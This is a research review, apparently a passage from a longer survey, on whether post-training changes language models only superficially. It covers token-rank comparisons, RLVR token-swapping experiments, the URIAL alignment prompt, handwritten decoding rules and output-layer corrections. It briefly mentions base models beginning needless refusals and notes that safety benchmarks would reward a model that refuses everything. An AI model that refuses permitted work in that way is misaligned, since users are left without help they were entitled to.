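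### What the shared prefix hides

The main result has the same problem, because at every position the base model reads a prefix that the aligned model wrote. Agreement shows what the base model would write next after that prefix, but not that it would have written the prefix by itself.

Suppose an aligned model writes an answer of 200 tokens, and 10 of the positions are shifted. That is 5%, in line with the results above. A token that ranks fourth or lower can't have a probability above 25%, because at least three other tokens are as likely or likelier. Say the base model gives each of the ten tokens a probability of 5%, while the aligned model gives each 90%. The chance of choosing all ten is:

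- Base model: 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion
- Aligned model: 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%

Even if the base model gave each of the ten tokens the maximum probability of 25%, it would choose all ten only about once in a million attempts. The two models can therefore agree on the top token at or just under 95% of positions even though the base model would almost never write this answer.

The calculation concerns the exact wording, and the base model may be able to give the same information in other words. A reader loses little without the ten tokens if they are greetings and connectives, but if one of them starts a line of reasoning, the base model may reach a different conclusion. In Wang and Zhou's example of the shopper buying glasses, changing only the first token turned a wrong total into the right one. Both kinds of answer would have the same number of shifted positions, so we can't tell from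 that number alone how much the training mattered.

A few tokens can strongly affect the text that follows. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a small aligned model inserted stylistic tokens such as "Sure" while a larger base model, Llama-3-70B, wrote most of the text. These tokens narrowed the base model's continuations to the range typical of aligned models. The result fits the hypothesis, since the base model could evidently produce such text already. But it needed another model to supply the tokens, and continuations that vary less aren't necessarily correct.

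### Equal ranks, different probabilities

Ranks also discard the size of the probabilities. The earlier "Yes" and "Well" example would count as unshifted, although the base model gives "Yes" 60% and the aligned model gives it 90%. With sampling, the base model will produce "Well" four times as often as the aligned model. Over 20 such positions, the aligned model would produce the top token every time in 12% of attempts (0.9²⁰), and the base model in about 1 attempt in 27,000 (0.6²⁰).

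Small differences like these add up over a response. If P is the aligned model and Q the base model, the KL divergence between them over whole responses is a sum over positions:

D(P‖Q) = Σₜ E[ D(pₜ‖qₜ) ]

Here pₜ and qₜ are the two models' probabilities for token t, and E is the average over prefixes that the aligned model writes. Suppose again that only two tokens are possible at each position. Each of the ten shifted positions in the 200-token answer then has a divergence of about 2.4, for a total of 24. If the other 190 positions all differed as much as the "Yes" and "Well" example, at 0.23 each, they would add another 43. Most of the difference between the models would then be at positions that the method classes as unshifted.

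Real models probably differ much less than that at most positions, because the base model's probabilities in Lin and colleagues' measurements were so close to 1. To find out how much they differ, researchers have to measure the distance between the two models' probabilities instead of comparing ranks.

### Reinforcement learning changes fewer positions

Questions about dogs and cartoon characters don't require much reasoning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that stylistic tokens account for much of the gap between base and chat models, but argues that reasoning abilities may not be as superficial.

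*The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' categories to reasoning and mathematics problems. After supervised fine-tuning, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted, close to the shares for the chat models. GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. After GRPO, 95.1% of positions were unshifted and only 0.2% were shifted. If the shifted share measured how deep a change goes, reinforcement learning would be far more superficial than supervised fine-tuning.

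Meng, Huang and colleagues examined this more closely in *Sparse but Critical* (2026) by comparing the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it with RLVR. One was trained with SimpleRL, a recipe that uses GRPO. The other was trained with DAPO, which has no penalty for moving away from the base model and lets a single update raise a token's probability further than GRPO does. The test problems came from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students.

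As in Lin and colleagues' method, both models read the same prefixes, which the RLVR model had written. But Meng and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model's probabilities with the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Unlike the KL divergence, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. In the "Yes" and "Well" example, it is 0.06.

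The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. These figures somewhat understate the differences between the models because Meng and colleagues first kept only the most likely tokens that together held 70% of the probability, as the software did when sampling. If one model gives a token 75% and the other gives it 99%, only that token is kept for both, and the measured divergence is zero. When they repeated the measurement with estimates of the full probabilities, the divergence was still close to zero at the great majority of positions. They also found this pattern in Mistral-Small-24B and in a smaller Qwen model trained with RLVR for longer.

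Supervised fine-tuning changed the model far more than reinforcement learning did. Meng and colleagues trained the same base model on 42,000 examples distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the divergence rose throughout its responses. In a comparison with equal numbers of examples and training steps, the relative change in the weights was 2.4 times as large after supervised fine-tuning as after reinforcement learning for the 32B model, and 7 times as large for a 7B model.

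### Swapping tokens between the models

Meng and colleagues then tested whether the few positions that did change were responsible for the better scores. Their procedure combines the two models in one response:

1. At each position, measure the divergence between the base model and the RLVR model.
2. If it is below a set threshold, take the next token from the main model.
3. If it is above the threshold, take the next token from the other model.
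4. After a set number of these interventions, let the main model finish the response alone.

When the base model is the main model, the experiment measures how many tokens must be swapped for the RLVR model's to match the RLVR model's accuracy. When the RLVR model is the main model, it measures how many tokens must be swapped for the base model's to undo the improvement. The table counts only swaps that changed the token.

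| Exam and RLVR method | Main model | Tokens swapped per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Base | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| | RLVR | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| | RLVR | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Base | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
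| | RLVR | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Base | 230 | 6.5% | 5.0% | over 33% |
| | RLVR | 181 | 9.9% | 32.0% | under 4.5% |

On AIME 2024, replacing 38 tokens in each response tripled the base model's accuracy, and replacing 29 of the SimpleRL model's tokens removed its entire advantage. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps rose, and even the first few had a measurable effect. The few tokens that differ can therefore have a large effect on accuracy, even though the models would look nearly identical if compared only by the share of unchanged positions.

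In this experiment, the RLVR model processed every prefix, and the procedure used its probabilities to decide both where to intervene and what to write, so the base model did not solve the problems by itself. The result does show that the base model can do most of the work between interventions. It can do the algebra and continue an argument, but it often goes in the wrong direction. The changed tokens affected whether the answer was right, so the result fits the wide reading of the hypothesis but not the narrow one.

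The swaps that undid the improvement are a little harder to interpret. On AIME 2025, mixing in the base model's tokens brought the SimpleRL model's accuracy below 4%, although the base model alone scored 5.3%. This small gap could be chance, but switching between models may also lower accuracy in itself. If so, part of the drop comes from the switching rather than from the loss of what the model had learned.

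Meng and colleagues found that the base model's substitute tokens were usually plausible, and that a human reader would often consider them interchangeable with the originals. The swaps still led to different reasoning and different results. The identity of a token also did not show whether it mattered. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at positions with high divergence, yet the models hardly differed at the overwhelming majority of places where it occurred. Similarly, "however" may be a polite transition in one answer and the start of a correction in another. Sorting tokens into style and content by looking at them, as Lin and colleagues did, is therefore unreliable for reasoning.

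### Choosing among likely tokens

Where the models differed substantially, the RLVR model's most probable token was seldom improbable under the base model. Meng and colleagues looked at positions with a divergence above 0.1. At about 30% of them, both models had the same top token and only the probabilities differed. The RLVR model's top token was among the base model's top three at over 80% of these positions for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. The base model had given that token a probability below 1% at about 5% of these positions for DAPO and almost none for SimpleRL.

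This explains how *The Imitation Game* could find only 0.2% of positions shifted after GRPO. Lin and colleagues' method counts a position as shifted only if the chosen token is outside the base model's top three, and most of the changes from reinforcement learning occur within the top three. The SimpleRL model tripled its base model's accuracy on AIME 2024 largely through changes that this method would classify as marginal or unshifted.

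A response can be unlikely even when each of its tokens is likely, so this comparison doesn't show that the base model could already do everything the RLVR model does. If the base model gave each of the 38 inserted tokens a probability of 30%, it would choose all of them less than once in 10¹⁹ attempts. The true chance of success is much higher, because other wordings could also lead to the right answer. Only testing the base model on whole problems can show how high it is, and the argument over whether RLVR adds abilities depends on such tests.

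Meng and colleagues also caution that promoting unlikely tokens may matter, even though it happens rarely. DAPO did it more often than SimpleRL and produced the more accurate model. DAPO also changed some predictions the base model had been confident about, while SimpleRL mostly changed ones it had been unsure about.

### Which tokens to replace

A follow-up from the same team, by Huang, Meng and colleagues, asked how to find the tokens that matter most. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), they argue that a divergence shows how much the probabilities changed but not which tokens gained and which lost. They used the difference in log-probability instead:

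Δ log p = ln p(token | RLVR model) − ln p(token | base model)

At each position, the base model samples a token. If Δ log p for that token is below a negative threshold, training has made the token less likely, and the procedure replaces it with one sampled from the RLVR model. In the "Yes" and "Well" example, the procedure would keep a sampled "Yes", whose difference is +0.41, and replace a sampled "Well", whose difference is −1.39. A rule based on divergence can't make this distinction, because the divergence at a position is the same whichever token the base model samples.

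Huang and colleagues tested three RLVR models on AIME 2024. Replacing between 5% and 30% of the base model's tokens was enough to match the RLVR model's accuracy, depending on the model and the rule. The log-probability rule needed the fewest replacements:

| RLVR model | Tokens replaced | Accuracy with replacements | Accuracy of the RLVR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO (32B) | 8.8% | 52.0% | 52.6% |
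| ORZ (32B) | 10.8% | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| UniReason (14B) | 5.4% | 53.7% | 54.6% |

A rule based on KL divergence needed more replacements, and one that replaced tokens wherever the base model was uncertain needed even more. Replacing tokens at random positions improved accuracy much more slowly, as Meng and colleagues had also found, so not all text from the better model helps equally. The DAPO score is higher than in the earlier experiment, probably because Huang and colleagues allowed responses of up to 20,000 tokens instead of 8,000.

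They also offer an explanation for why so few positions change. In RLVR, the size of the push that a sampled token gives to the model's scores for the next token is

2|w|(1 − p)

where p is the token's current probability and w depends mainly on how well the whole response scored compared with the others. A token with a probability of 99% produces a push of 0.02|w|, and one with a probability of 10% produces 1.8|w|, which is 90 times as large. Most tokens in a piece of text are easy to predict from what precedes them, so training hardly affects them. On this account, the high share of unchanged positions reflects how predictable text is, and says little about the importance of what the model learned.

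The factor (1 − p) also appears in supervised fine-tuning, so it can't by itself explain why supervised fine-tuning changes a model so much more than RLVR does. The difference more likely comes from the source of the training text. RLVR trains a model on its own responses, which consist mostly of tokens it was already likely to produce, while supervised fine-tuning trains it on text from other sources, which contains many tokens it was unlikely to produce.

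Unlikely tokens were necessary for the improvement. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO while excluding the least likely tokens from the responses it generated during training. Excluding only the tokens that made up the bottom 5% of probability made the trained model substantially less accurate, and excluding more lowered its accuracy further. RLVR may mostly reorder tokens that the base model already ranks highly, but it also reinforces some writing that the model would rarely produce.

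Results for individual problems suggest that steering has limits. On some problems, accuracy stayed at zero however many tokens Huang and colleagues replaced, which is unsurprising because replacement can't be expected to do much better than the RLVR model that supplies the tokens. On a few others, replacing a small number of tokens made the base model less accurate. When Huang and colleagues read the responses, some of the new tokens appeared to have taken the base model in an unfamiliar direction, and it could not continue coherently. Its accuracy recovered only when the RLVR model supplied more of the text.

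## Turning a base model into an assistant with a prompt

The token-by-token comparison suggested that a base model can answer well once it has a suitable opening to continue. If so, a prompt might replace post-training. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment"), a fixed text placed before every question given to the base model.

### What the prompt contains

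URIAL is 1,011 tokens long, or 671 words. It starts with a system prompt that Lin and colleagues adapted from the one for Llama-2's chat models. The system prompt describes a helpful, respectful and honest assistant that gives well-structured answers and may refuse controversial requests. Three example exchanges follow. One user asks about types of renewable energy, another asks how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and a third wants to torture a friend who stole some money.

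Lin and colleagues had noticed that when a base model was given plainly written examples, people often disliked its answers, even if the answers had no factual errors. They therefore rewrote the example answers in the style of ChatGPT. The answers about energy and the detective open with a greeting and a restatement of the question, followed by a numbered list in which each item has a topic, a colon and some details. They end with a short summary and an offer of more help. In the answer about torture, the assistant sympathises, declines, and suggests talking to someone trusted or going to the authorities.

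### Scores against the official assistants

Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on the same 1,000 prompts as in their token comparison. GPT-4 graded the answers to the 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the safety of the answers to the 200 harmful ones. The averages over all six qualities were:

| Base model | With headings for query and answer only | With URIAL | Official tuned version |
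|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Llama-2-7b with URIAL fell short of the chat version almost entirely on safety, where it scored 4.29 against 5.00. On the other five qualities, it averaged 4.34 and the chat version averaged 4.36. Adding five more examples, one of them about safety, raised the safety score to 4.97 but lowered the others. The exact examples did not seem to matter much, since Mistral-7b scored 4.64 with a different set of three. Llama-2-70b scored 4.62 with only one example.

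The scores may overstate the quality of URIAL's answers, because the prompt demonstrates the kind of presentation that the graders reward. Llama-2-7b scored 3.56 for factual accuracy with plain examples and no system prompt, compared with 4.16 with URIAL. The answers may have become more accurate, but GPT-4 may also have given credit for their layout. Human judges who compared 100 pairs of answers rated 71% of the Mistral pairs and 75% of the Llama-2-70b pairs equal. They preferred URIAL's answer in most of the rest, by 20% to 9% for Mistral and 17% to 8% for Llama-2-70b, but these differences could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

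Lin and colleagues did not recommend URIAL as a general replacement for post-training. They thought coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need tuning, and in their test the prompted models were weak at coding and mathematics.

### A test with follow-up questions

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on nine base models, including the base version of GPT-4. They used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions and their follow-ups out of 10. The prompt they print differs slightly from the one in Lin and colleagues' paper. It keeps the renewable energy question but replaces the other two with a school mathematics problem and a question about deep-frying a turkey.

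The official tuned version had the higher average in all nine cases. Five of them show the pattern:

| Base model | URIAL, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Tuned, first turn | Tuned, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
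| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

On the first turn, URIAL beat the tuned versions of Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, the same two models for which Lin and colleagues had reported a win. Their result therefore holds on a different test, but not for the other models. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the first-turn score rose by only 0.10 with URIAL but by 1.59 for the tuned versions. Meta's post-training may have improved a great deal between the two. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that URIAL's examples may suit the older models, for which Lin and colleagues chose them.

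For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was widest in mathematics, where URIAL averaged 3.25 over both turns and the tuned version averaged 6.50. It was below one point in the humanities and in science. This fits the wide reading of the hypothesis, which predicts that a prompt will fall short where the base model seldom follows the right procedure. But the gap was as large in role-play as in coding, about two points, and each category has only ten questions.

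URIAL did worst on the second turn. None of its three examples contains a follow-up question, which Zhao and colleagues suspected was the reason. When they extended each example to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three two-turn examples to the original prompt instead, under a separate label, raised it to 6.71. The same addition raised Mistral-7B-v0.2's score from 5.55 to 6.31, while its tuned version scored 7.21. For both models, two-turn examples closed about half the gap with the tuned version. LIMA had the same weakness before Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to its training set.

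### What the decoding settings contribute

Lin and colleagues had used greedy decoding with a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of any token that has already appeared. MT-Bench normally has no such penalty, and samples at a temperature that depends on the topic. Temperature controls how closely sampling sticks to the likeliest tokens:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/T)

If a base model gives "Yes" a probability of 60% and "Well" 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 69% and 31%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%, which is equivalent to greedy decoding.

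The base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with URIAL's settings but none of its examples, compared with 7.00 with the full prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that the base model's score depended heavily on the settings, especially the temperature, while the tuned model did about equally well under all of them. One effect of fine-tuning, then, is to concentrate probability on good tokens, so that random sampling does little harm. Greedy decoding gives a base model some of the same benefit without fine-tuning, because it always picks the most likely token.

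MT-Bench may make the unprompted base model look better than it is. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 single-turn questions, a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. With only its decoding settings adjusted, Mistral-7B-v0.2 won 2.9% of these comparisons, compared with 12.0% when the prompt included one example and 14.9% when it included ten.

### What the examples contribute

Zhao and colleagues then took the prompt apart. Removing the written rules made little difference, so most of the effect came from the examples. They also changed how the questions and answers in the examples went together, with these first-turn scores:

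| Contents of the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Each answer moved to the next question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Answers from a different kind of task | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Three answers on their own worked almost as well as three complete question-and-answer examples. The examples evidently helped by showing what a good answer looks like, rather than by showing that an answer should address the question before it. Pairing questions with mismatched answers was worse than giving no examples at all, probably because the model copied the mismatch. In classification tasks, by contrast, earlier research had found that random labels in the examples do little harm.

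With six examples instead of three, complete pairs scored higher than answers alone, 7.81 to 6.98 for Llama-3.1-8B. That comparison is a little unfair to answers alone, because Zhao and colleagues picked the three extra examples by searching for complete pairs that raised the MT-Bench score.

### Training on answers without questions

The same thing happens in fine-tuning. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on LIMA's 1,030 responses with the instructions deleted. This model won 43.3% of comparisons against a copy tuned on both instructions and responses (50% would mean equal quality). The untuned base model won 2.4% against the same copy.

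Some of LIMA's responses begin by rephrasing the question, which could have revealed the missing instructions. But Hewitt and colleagues estimated that fewer than 10% do, and removing the rephrasings hardly changed the result for a second model, OLMo-7B.

They suspected that base models can already tell which answer belongs to which question. To check, they took pairs of instructions and tested how often

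P(right response | instruction) > P(response to another instruction | instruction)

The base version of Llama-2-7B got 80.4% of pairs right and the tuned version 77.4%, compared with 50% for guessing, so tuning did not improve accuracy. A base model can pass this test and still not answer, because it may give a higher probability to a continuation outside the pair, such as another question.

It turned out that the training responses did not even need to resemble the answers that users want. Hewitt and colleagues tuned copies of each base model on one narrow task at a time and measured win rates against the normally tuned copy:

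| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 school mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

When asked how US states got their names, the model trained on poems replied in ordinary prose. The model trained on mathematics usually gave ordinary answers too, but ended them with four hash signs and a number, as its training examples did. The exception was the model trained on chess, which answered nearly everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues think this is partly because nearly all games begin with one of a few moves, which makes the opening very easy to predict.

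### Three rules written by hand

Even if an aligned model and its base disagree on few tokens, it could be hard to know which ones to change. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves without any simple way to find and correct the other 5%. They tested whether simple changes were enough for following instructions by writing three rules and combining them with the base model:

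P(token) ∝ P_base(token) × P_rules(token)

Each rule adds to or subtracts from a token's score. Adding 4 to the score multiplies the token's weight by e⁴, or about 55, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

1. Raise the score of the token that ends the response a little more with each token written.
2. Change the scores of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. For example, lower "I", "We" and "should", with which base models often began needless refusals.
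3. Lower the score of every token that has already appeared in the response.

With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with the normally tuned copy, about as many as after training on mathematics or poems. Dropping the first rule cut the figure to 10.4%, the second to 16.3% and the third to 14.3%. The third rule works much like URIAL's repetition penalty. Much of the difference between a base model and a basic assistant therefore seems to be that the assistant ends its responses at the right point and doesn't repeat itself.

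The rules contain no information about recipes or US states, so whatever the model got right about those topics came from pretraining. But with a win rate of 24.4%, it still clearly lost, and its opponent was only a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on LIMA's examples. Hewitt and colleagues print three sample answers and consider only one of them, about the rules of kickball, really good.

If Llama-2's pretraining data included questions joined to answers, as Qwen's may have, it would be less surprising that so little prompting turns Llama-2 into an assistant. OLMo-7B is a useful check because its developers did not deliberately include such data. Its results were similar.

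### The same examples in the prompt or in training

A prompt and a fine-tuning set can contain the same examples, so researchers can compare the two methods directly. Zhao and colleagues did this with SkillMix, a collection of 4,000 examples written by GPT-4 Turbo. They put 3 to 250 examples in the prompt, as far as the models' input limits allowed, and fine-tuned on 3 to 4,000.

First-turn scores with prompting levelled off after 10 to 30 examples. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, prompting and fine-tuning were nearly equal up to 50 examples, after which fine-tuning continued to improve. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match prompting's best score. Prompting can therefore work at least as well as fine-tuning when examples are scarce. Both methods did worse with lower-quality examples from another collection.

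Adding more SkillMix examples, which all have a single turn, to the prompt made follow-up answers worse, until they scored below those of the unprompted base model. Fine-tuning on the same examples improved follow-up answers, and Mistral almost caught up with its official tuned version. The base model could evidently learn to handle follow-ups from single-turn examples, so URIAL's poor second-turn scores are weak evidence that it lacked the ability. More likely, seeing many separate exchanges in the prompt led the model to treat the next question as separate too.

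Zhao and colleagues also used KL divergence to measure how far each method moved Mistral's predictions from the base model's along 25 existing answers. With URIAL, the difference was large for the first few tokens and then fell to almost zero. With fine-tuning, even on three examples, the difference lasted throughout the answers. The two methods can therefore affect the model's predictions differently even when they produce answers of similar quality. But the fall to almost zero may only mean that the unprompted model was imitating the part of the answer it had already seen, as in Lin and colleagues' comparison.

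### How closely a prompted model can copy an aligned one

Two answers can get the same grade and have little in common. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked whether a prompted base model can give the same answers as its aligned version. They used 434 controversial questions and 50 open-ended ones from LIMA's data. For each question, they sampled five answers from the base model and measured how many word stems each shared with the aligned model's answer:

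similarity = stems in both answers / stems in either answer

They kept the highest of the five values. Since the aligned model words its answers differently each time, they compared this with its similarity to itself, averaged over pairs of its own answers. For Llama-2-7B on the controversial questions, the results were:

| Prompt for the base model | Highest similarity to the chat model |
|---|---|
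| Question only | 0.11 |
| URIAL | 0.24 |
| URIAL's questions with the chat model's answers | 0.26 |
| The chat model's answers to similar questions | 0.27 |
| Examples plus a summary of the target answer | 0.31 |
| *Chat model compared with itself* | *0.36* |

On the open-ended questions, the best prompt scored 0.33, while the chat model compared with itself scored 0.34. Lake and colleagues concluded that the aligned model's behaviour can be recovered from the base model without fine-tuning.

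The near-match depends on the summary, which GPT-4 wrote from the answer the base model was supposed to reproduce. The prompt therefore supplies much of the content, and probably some of the words. Comparing the best of the base model's five attempts with an average also favours the base model. Averaging its five attempts too lowers the figure for the controversial questions from 0.31 to 0.25. Shared words are also a crude measure, because two answers can use nearly the same vocabulary and disagree. The experiment is decent evidence that a base model can write in the aligned model's style when it is given the content, but weaker evidence that it would produce the same content without the summary.

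Lake and colleagues also measured how alignment affects the variety of answers. On the controversial questions, the average similarity between a model's own answers was 0.17 for the base model, 0.23 with URIAL and 0.36 for the chat model. But the chat model's answers were about eleven times as long as the base model's, and they usually presented both sides, while most of the base model's took one. When a base answer contained something that the chat model had left out, GPT-4 tended to rate the base answer as unhelpful. The variety found across the base model's answers therefore mostly appeared within individual chat answers, and little useful information was lost.

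This matches the original view of alignment as choosing among outputs the base model already produces. Some of the rise in similarity may come from length alone, since long answers to the same question will share more words. The questions also had no single correct answer, so the study can't show whether a prompt recovers skill at mathematics or programming.

### Tasks with right answers

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, compared tuning a model with prompting an untuned one on tasks that mostly have a correct answer, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They tuned 90 models, starting from Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B and Mistral 7B. The main tuned models learned from 20,000 examples across 37 tasks. The untuned models got a few solved examples of the task in the prompt.

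Tuned models did well on the tasks where prompted base models did well, and the correlation was statistically significant. On six tasks unlike those in the training data, including logical deduction and school mathematics, no tuned model beat chance on any task where the prompted base model did not. Rewriting the prompts in harder language, translating them into Scottish Gaelic, or replacing informative labels such as "Premise" with "Input 1" lowered the performance of both kinds of model. Bigoulaeva and colleagues concluded that pretraining limits what a tuned model can do in the same way it limits the base model.

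The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it may appear, because some tasks are harder than others for almost any model. The two sets of scores would probably correlate even if tuning had added a lot. The finding about the six unfamiliar tasks is more direct evidence. But the main models were trained for only one pass over their 20,000 examples, and the largest had 13 billion parameters, so the result applies to light supervised fine-tuning and can't rule out that longer or different training adds abilities.

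### What a failed prompt can show

Lake and colleagues argue that if a natural-language prompt can consistently bring out a capacity, it is reasonable to say that the model has it. This seems right as long as the prompt doesn't supply the answer. URIAL contains nothing about most of the test questions, and a thousand tokens can't hold much knowledge. Some researchers count prompts as short programs for the same reason. When URIAL works, it shows that the weights already allowed the behaviour. It doesn't show that post-training would have changed the model in the same way, or that the behaviour came from ordinary web text.

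A prompt's failure to match tuning is harder to interpret, because a better prompt may exist. Zhao and colleagues looked for one by adding examples to URIAL one at a time, choosing from 100 candidates whichever raised the MT-Bench score most. The first addition raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.61, and two more raised it to 7.81, still below the tuned version's 8.27. They chose the examples using the test questions, so some of the gain may not carry over to other questions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the first addition raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 7.3% to 8.6% but lowered Mistral's from 8.2% to 7.5%.

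A prompt that works well for one model may also work poorly for another. Zhao and colleagues got mixed results when they tried examples they had found for Mistral on two other base models. *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models* (2024) describes an automatic search for alignment prompts, which produced better scores than URIAL and worked best when it optimised the prompt for the particular base model. The MT-Bench comparison used one fixed prompt for nine models, so it probably underestimates what some of them could do.

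Still, if a thorough search through many different prompts leaves a base model far behind in mathematics while training keeps improving it, it becomes less plausible that the right prompt exists but hasn't been found. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates for the first addition and fewer for the next two, which is too few to settle this.

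## Changing only the output layer

A prompt can affect every layer of a network, so URIAL's success doesn't show how deeply post-training changes a model. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested this by changing only the output layer, which scores the possible next tokens. They defined "superficial" as whatever a base model can gain from an aligned one through that layer alone.

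### How the correction works

By the time a network reaches its output layer, it has condensed the text so far into a list of numbers, h. The output layer multiplies h by a matrix, W, to get the token scores, which software then converts into probabilities. Chen and colleagues left the rest of the base model alone and added a learned correction, ΔW, to the matrix:

scores = (W + ΔW) h

Suppose h has two numbers. The first is 1 at the start of an answer and 0 elsewhere, and the second is 1 in the middle of a sum and 0 elsewhere. At the start of an answer, the base model gives the heading mark "##" a score of 3 and the word "To" a score of 2, so their probabilities are 73% and 27%. A correction that adds 2 to the weight between the first number and "To" raises that word's score to 4 and swaps the probabilities. In the middle of a sum, the first number is 0, so the correction doesn't change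 the scores.

The correction can't change how the network processes a given text. But the network reads each selected token before producing the next one, so a correction that changes the opening of a response can also change the calculations that follow.

To find ΔW, Chen and colleagues gave the aligned model and the corrected base model the same text and minimised the KL divergence between their predictions, summed over positions:

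loss = Σₜ D(pₜ‖qₜ)

Here pₜ is the aligned model's distribution for token t and qₜ is the corrected base model's. This is distillation, in which one model learns to copy another's probabilities. Chen and colleagues avoided training on new answers because those might contain knowledge the aligned model never had, in which case the correction would measure more than the effect of alignment.

### How much it recovered

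Chen and colleagues trained the correction on about 3,100 questions from four benchmarks and tested it on other questions from the same benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks were GSM8K, the school mathematics set, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. An answer to TruthfulQA counts only if it is both true and informative.

| Base model | Test | Base | With correction | Aligned | Share of gain recovered |
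|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 53% |
| | TruthfulQA | 34% | 66% | 68% | 94% |
| Llama-2-13B | GSM8K | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 62% |
| | TruthfulQA | 23% | 55% | 71% | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 22.4% | 27.7% | 44.0% | 25% |
| | TruthfulQA | 33% | 64% | 75% | 74% |
| Qwen 3B | GSM8K | 63.8% | 67.0% | 72.3% | 38% |
| | TruthfulQA | 40% | 65% | 74% | 74% |

Across the two Llama-2 models, the correction recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. It recovered much less of the mathematics gain for Mistral and Qwen, so 58% is not a general estimate of how much of alignment is superficial. The truthfulness figures are rough because the test had only 100 questions.

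The other two benchmarks measured toxic language and responses to harmful requests. The Llama-2-7B base model's responses to 66% of the harmful requests received the most harmful grade. With the correction, that fell to zero, matching the chat model, and the toxicity score fell from 0.77 to zero. The corrected 13B model also matched its chat version on both tests.

Fine-tuning on LIMA's examples made Llama-2-7B less safe, raising the share of its responses rated most harmful to 84%. LIMA's data contains very few refusals, so the tuning probably made the model more willing to answer without teaching it when to decline. In mathematics, Llama-2-7B scored only 5.8% after fine-tuning on LIMA's examples and 4.9% with URIAL. But these comparisons favour the correction, because it had learned from the aligned model's answers to the same kinds of questions as those in the tests.

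The safety tests penalise harmful answers but not needless refusals, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues then measured where in a response the correction helped. The base and aligned models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens, and there the correction brought the divergence close to zero. It helped less later in the response, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign of deeper knowledge.

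### The bakery problem

One GSM8K problem is to find the total cost of 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices without multiplying them by the quantities and answered $203. The aligned model calculated the cost of each item, $204, $160 and $330, and added them to get the correct answer, $694.

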